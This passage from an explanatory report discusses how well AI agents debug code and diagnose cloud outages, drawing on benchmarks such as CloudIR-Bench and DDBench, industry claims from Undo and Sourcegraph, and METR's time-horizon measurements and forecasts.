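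Scoring these comparisons automatically is risky. *CloudIR-Bench* (2026) tests whether models can find the causes of cloud outages from incident reports. In one case, users couldn't upload files because of a change to the settings of a load balancer, which spreads traffic across servers. The model blamed a generic "backend service, API, or database" problem, but its answer still scored highly on standard measures that count matching words because it correctly repeated that file uploads had failed. Most errors in the benchmark came from hallucinations and poor reasoning where the reports contained too little information.

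Detailed reports from companies are few and small in scale. In *Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems*, Jansson, Strandberg and colleagues (2026) tried agents on overnight test failures at Westermo, a Swedish maker of network equipment. They ran the agents 120 times and had six practitioners judge the agents' reports, but they used only two real failures. That is too few for a reliable accuracy rate, though the study can help a team design such a system.

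### Information or better models?

Undo argues that agents lack information rather than intelligence, as Law put it in June. In the July interview with Deslandes, Williamson complained that talk about how clever the next model will be stops companies from investing in things they know will work.

Sourcegraph makes almost the same argument about a different kind of information. According to Sawers, its agents began to fail regularly in codebases of more than about 400,000 lines when they used ordinary search tools. On one task, an agent made 96 tool calls over 84 minutes, while an agent with better search needed five calls and less than five minutes. Sourcegraph sells code search and Undo sells recordings, so each thinks agents lack the information its own product provides. Sourcegraph also found that extra tools made agents worse on some tasks, because the agents took in too much irrelevant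 code.

DDBench suggests that both information and intelligence matter. The notes raised the average success rate by 19 points, and the best and worst models were 45 points apart when they had the same information. Even with notes, the models failed half the time. Better models also need less help, and in the tests on short programs, the strongest one gained nothing from a debugger.

Undo is right that reasoning can't always make up for missing facts. If several causes would fit the same code, logs and crash report, even a perfect model could not tell which one was responsible. But an agent can often collect more facts by adding logging, writing a test that triggers the fault, or turning on a memory checker. A better model should be better at choosing among these methods. Undo's argument is strongest for failures that nobody can reproduce, because someone has to save the information before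 or during the failure.

Whether agents can debug AI-written code is hard to settle with older tests because AI systems are improving so quickly. METR measures these systems by their time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the system completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that this horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months on METR's tasks, which are mostly software. Public models reach horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks whose answers can be checked.

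The survey is already dated, because Coleman Parkes finished its fieldwork for Undo in August. If time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they roughly doubled in the four months to December (2^(4 ÷ 3.6) ≈ 2.2) and grew about eightfold in the 11 months since January, when the earliest incidents the leaders described took place. In November alone, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. DDBench is dated too. Opus 4.6, the best model in it without notes, came out early in the year, and people in METR's November pilot worked much faster with the newer Fable 5.

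Forecasters have also had trouble keeping up. In January, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of 2026. By early March, the estimate for Opus 4.6 was already about 12 hours, with a plausible range of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

The trend is more reliable than any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put the 27-hour figure anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

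It is also unclear how far these gains carry over to outages. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models are still weaker at tasks that need judgment. AI companies can train models most easily where a computer can check the answer. A computer can check a fix for a reproducible bug by testing whether the program still fails, but even a confident, detailed explanation of an outage that happened once may be impossible to test. Agents should therefore improve fastest on bugs that engineers can reproduce.

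Williamson told Deslandes that AI agents are already taking over the "shallow" bugs that Undo used to handle along with deep ones. Undo had not worried about coding agents until the middle of 2025. Because Undo sells debugging tools, it has little reason to exaggerate how many bugs its customers can fix without them. Williamson's account is therefore fairly good evidence that agents were becoming able to fix more kinds of bugs on their own even before the survey began.
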